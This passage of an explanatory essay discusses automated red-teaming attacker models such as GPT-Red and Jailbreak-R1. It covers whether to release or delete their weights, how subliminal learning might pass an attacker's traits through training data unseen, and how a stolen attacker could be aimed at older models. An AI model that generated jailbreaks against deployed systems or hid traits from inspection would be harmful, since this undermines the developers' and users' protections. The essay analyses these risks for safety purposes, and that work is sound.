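Paulus and colleagues published the code for AdvGame and present its attacker as a general-purpose red-teaming agent that others can deploy directly against any target model. It is unclear whether they also released the trained attacker's weights, but its starting models were already public, so someone with enough computing power could use the code to train a similar attacker. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its general-purpose attacker in-house.

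*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* also has published code. The *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) project released the attacker itself, a 7.6-billion-parameter model trained to write varied jailbreaks. Its weights are public but gated, under an Apache licence. That licence generally allows people to modify and redistribute a work, so the gate on the original page doesn't necessarily control access to later copies.

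*MAGIC* trains its attacker and defender as separate models. Its developers published a defender, *MAGIC-Llama3.1-8B-Instruct*, on its own page, which doesn't show whether they released, kept or deleted the attacker. Because the weights are separate, the developers could choose any of these, and people who want the safer chat model can have it without also receiving a trained attacker.

The computing power needed to train an attacker helps explain why OpenAI's policy differs from those of the academic groups. OpenAI spent about as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning stage of a production model, so few people could recreate it, and withholding the weights limits who can use its abilities. Withholding an 8-billion-parameter attacker that others can retrain in an afternoon would achieve much less. Releasing it also has a larger scientific benefit, because many research groups can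 run and test a model of that size.

### Whether traits can leave through the data

The text an attacker wrote remains after developers isolate or delete its weights. If that text could pass on the attacker's dispositions, isolating the weights would protect the released model less than it appears to.

Research on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how they prompted a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned the trait. The student sometimes acquired it and gave enthusiastic answers about cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and they also demonstrated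 it in Qwen2.5 7B. Another group later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies to a teacher and student that start from the same weights. A simplified version with a single numerical output shows how it works. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For some unrelated input, let J be the list of how fast the output rises as each weight increases. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J · d, where the dot stands for the inner product. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's output takes the step

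η · (J · d) · J

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with d, the teacher's own change, is

η · (J · d)²

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on inputs about any topic never moves the student against the teacher's overall change, and usually moves it partly in the same direction.

This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. For example, suppose d is (0.2, 0.1), J is (1, −1) and η is 0.1. The inner product of J and d is 0.1, so the student's step is (0.01, −0.01). The student's first weight moves towards the teacher's first weight, but its second moves away from the teacher's second. A trait that depended mainly on the second weight would get weaker. This may partly explain why students acquire the trait only sometimes.

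Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later tested this on base language models, which have not yet had chat training, and found that transfer could still occur when the teacher and student differed in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, instead ties the effect to adapter training. These studies used different set-ups, so it is too early to assume that an attacker from an unrelated model family is safe to learn from, or that a related one is dangerous.

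Reading training data may not reveal which traits a model will pick up from it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student trained on a teacher's number sequences often became more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, sometimes in addition to the teacher's own trait. If something similar happened with an attacker as the teacher, testing the student only for the attacker's most common tactic could miss a related change, such as a greater tendency to claim authority it doesn't have.

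In subliminal learning, the student learns to produce the teacher's text, but the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 are prompts. The defender writes its own reply to each attack and learns from the reward for that reply. Its gradient, given earlier, runs only through the reply, so it doesn't learn to imitate the attack. The argument that a squared term pushes the student toward the teacher therefore doesn't apply. Reading attacks could still change the defender's dispositions in other ways, but subliminal learning gives no particular reason to expect those changes to make it more like the attacker.

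This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of training work. No experiment described here tested whether an attacker's traits reach a defender through prompts.

The protection also depends on how the developer uses the attacks. If a developer fine-tuned a model on whole transcripts, including the attacks, the model would learn to write them. The same would happen if a developer used an old attacker's output as examples for a new attacker, which could then pick up the old one's habits even after the old weights were gone. Published attacks might also end up in the text used to pretrain later models, and pretraining normally teaches a model to predict every word. The few examples in a research paper would be a tiny part of that text, but large public collections of attacks could matter more.

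Self-RedTeam's ordinary example answers are safer in this respect. The model learns to imitate them, but its original version wrote them before any attack training, so they can't carry a trait the attacker acquired later.

Researchers could test whether an attacker's tendencies transfer to models trained on its outputs. They could ask a trained attacker, without its attack instructions, to continue number sequences, then train a copy of its starting model on the results. They would train a second copy on sequences continued by the starting model itself. If only the first copy became more deceptive in ordinary conversations, the attacker would have passed on a tendency through data unrelated to attacks. This would also be evidence that the attacker had the tendency outside its role.

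### Whether to keep a strong attacker

The main reason to keep a strong attacker is to find weaknesses in the next model before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated red-teaming to discover and patch attacks before outsiders could use them against its browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf.

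A developer could instead save the attacks and delete the attacker. OpenAI already reuses some of GPT-Red's attacks as tests. But saved attacks, like any fixed list, can't adapt to a new model, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* argues that red-teaming has to keep adapting as attackers and defenders evolve.

That supports keeping one good attacker more than it supports keeping every version. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers and defenders from different points in the same training run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. A developer could therefore probably delete an old attacker once its successor had outperformed it against a broad set of targets. The old attacker isn't necessarily needed to build the next one either, since OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5.

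Even the best attacker model doesn't find every vulnerability. The Next Web reports that GPT-Red is weak at long, multi-turn attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still find problems it misses. Keeping GPT-Red reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the need for other kinds of testing.

The most serious argument against keeping attackers is that they could be stolen. GPT-Red works against many kinds of agent and follows high-level guidance about strategy, so a thief could direct it at new targets without much expertise. The thief would also get most of GPT-5.5's general ability, which OpenAI preserved in GPT-Red by mixing ordinary tasks into its training.

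A stolen attacker could also stay useful to criminals after its developer had little left to learn from it. According to The Next Web, more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, while fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's newest models will presumably keep getting harder for GPT-Red to break, but a thief could attack older models that companies still run, or other developers' models if the skill transfers to them.

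Someone who stole GPT-Red would face some handicaps. GPT-Red does best when it can query its target repeatedly, and in training it often saw the probabilities that the target gave to its words. A commercial product may limit queries and hide those probabilities. In OpenAI's rerun of the human red-teaming competition, the target models also lacked the system-level protections of deployed products. Wallace and colleagues note that this inflates GPT-Red's success rates compared with those of real attackers.

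Developers can also give others some of the benefits of an attacker without sharing its weights. OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation describes a managed service that enterprise customers can use to test AI applications and agents that they own or have permission to test. It directs others to Promptfoo, an open-source tool. The documentation doesn't mention GPT-Red, so it is unclear whether the service uses GPT-Red or its attacks.

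OpenAI gives outsiders more access to its models for finding software flaws than to GPT-Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the company limited GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users, and OpenAI plans to expand trusted defenders' access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may restrict GPT-Red more because outsiders can do less to fix the weaknesses it finds. A software company can patch its own code, while a company that runs an agent on someone else's model can add filters or restrict the agent's tools but must rely on the model's developer to retrain it to resist the attack.

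Whether developers keep or delete the weights matters less for smaller attackers. Liu and colleagues' model would be cheap to recreate, so its developers would lose little by deleting it, but doing so would prevent little misuse because anyone with the public code could train another. Deleting GPT-Red would do more to prevent misuse, but OpenAI would have to spend much more to recreate it if it needed the model again.

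Deleting GPT-Red would also destroy evidence about lasting dispositions, because no one could then compare it with GPT-5.5 on ordinary tasks. Outside researchers can't make that comparison unless OpenAI gives them access. OpenAI plans to replace GPT-Red with a stronger attacker, and could make the comparison before deciding whether to delete GPT-Red.
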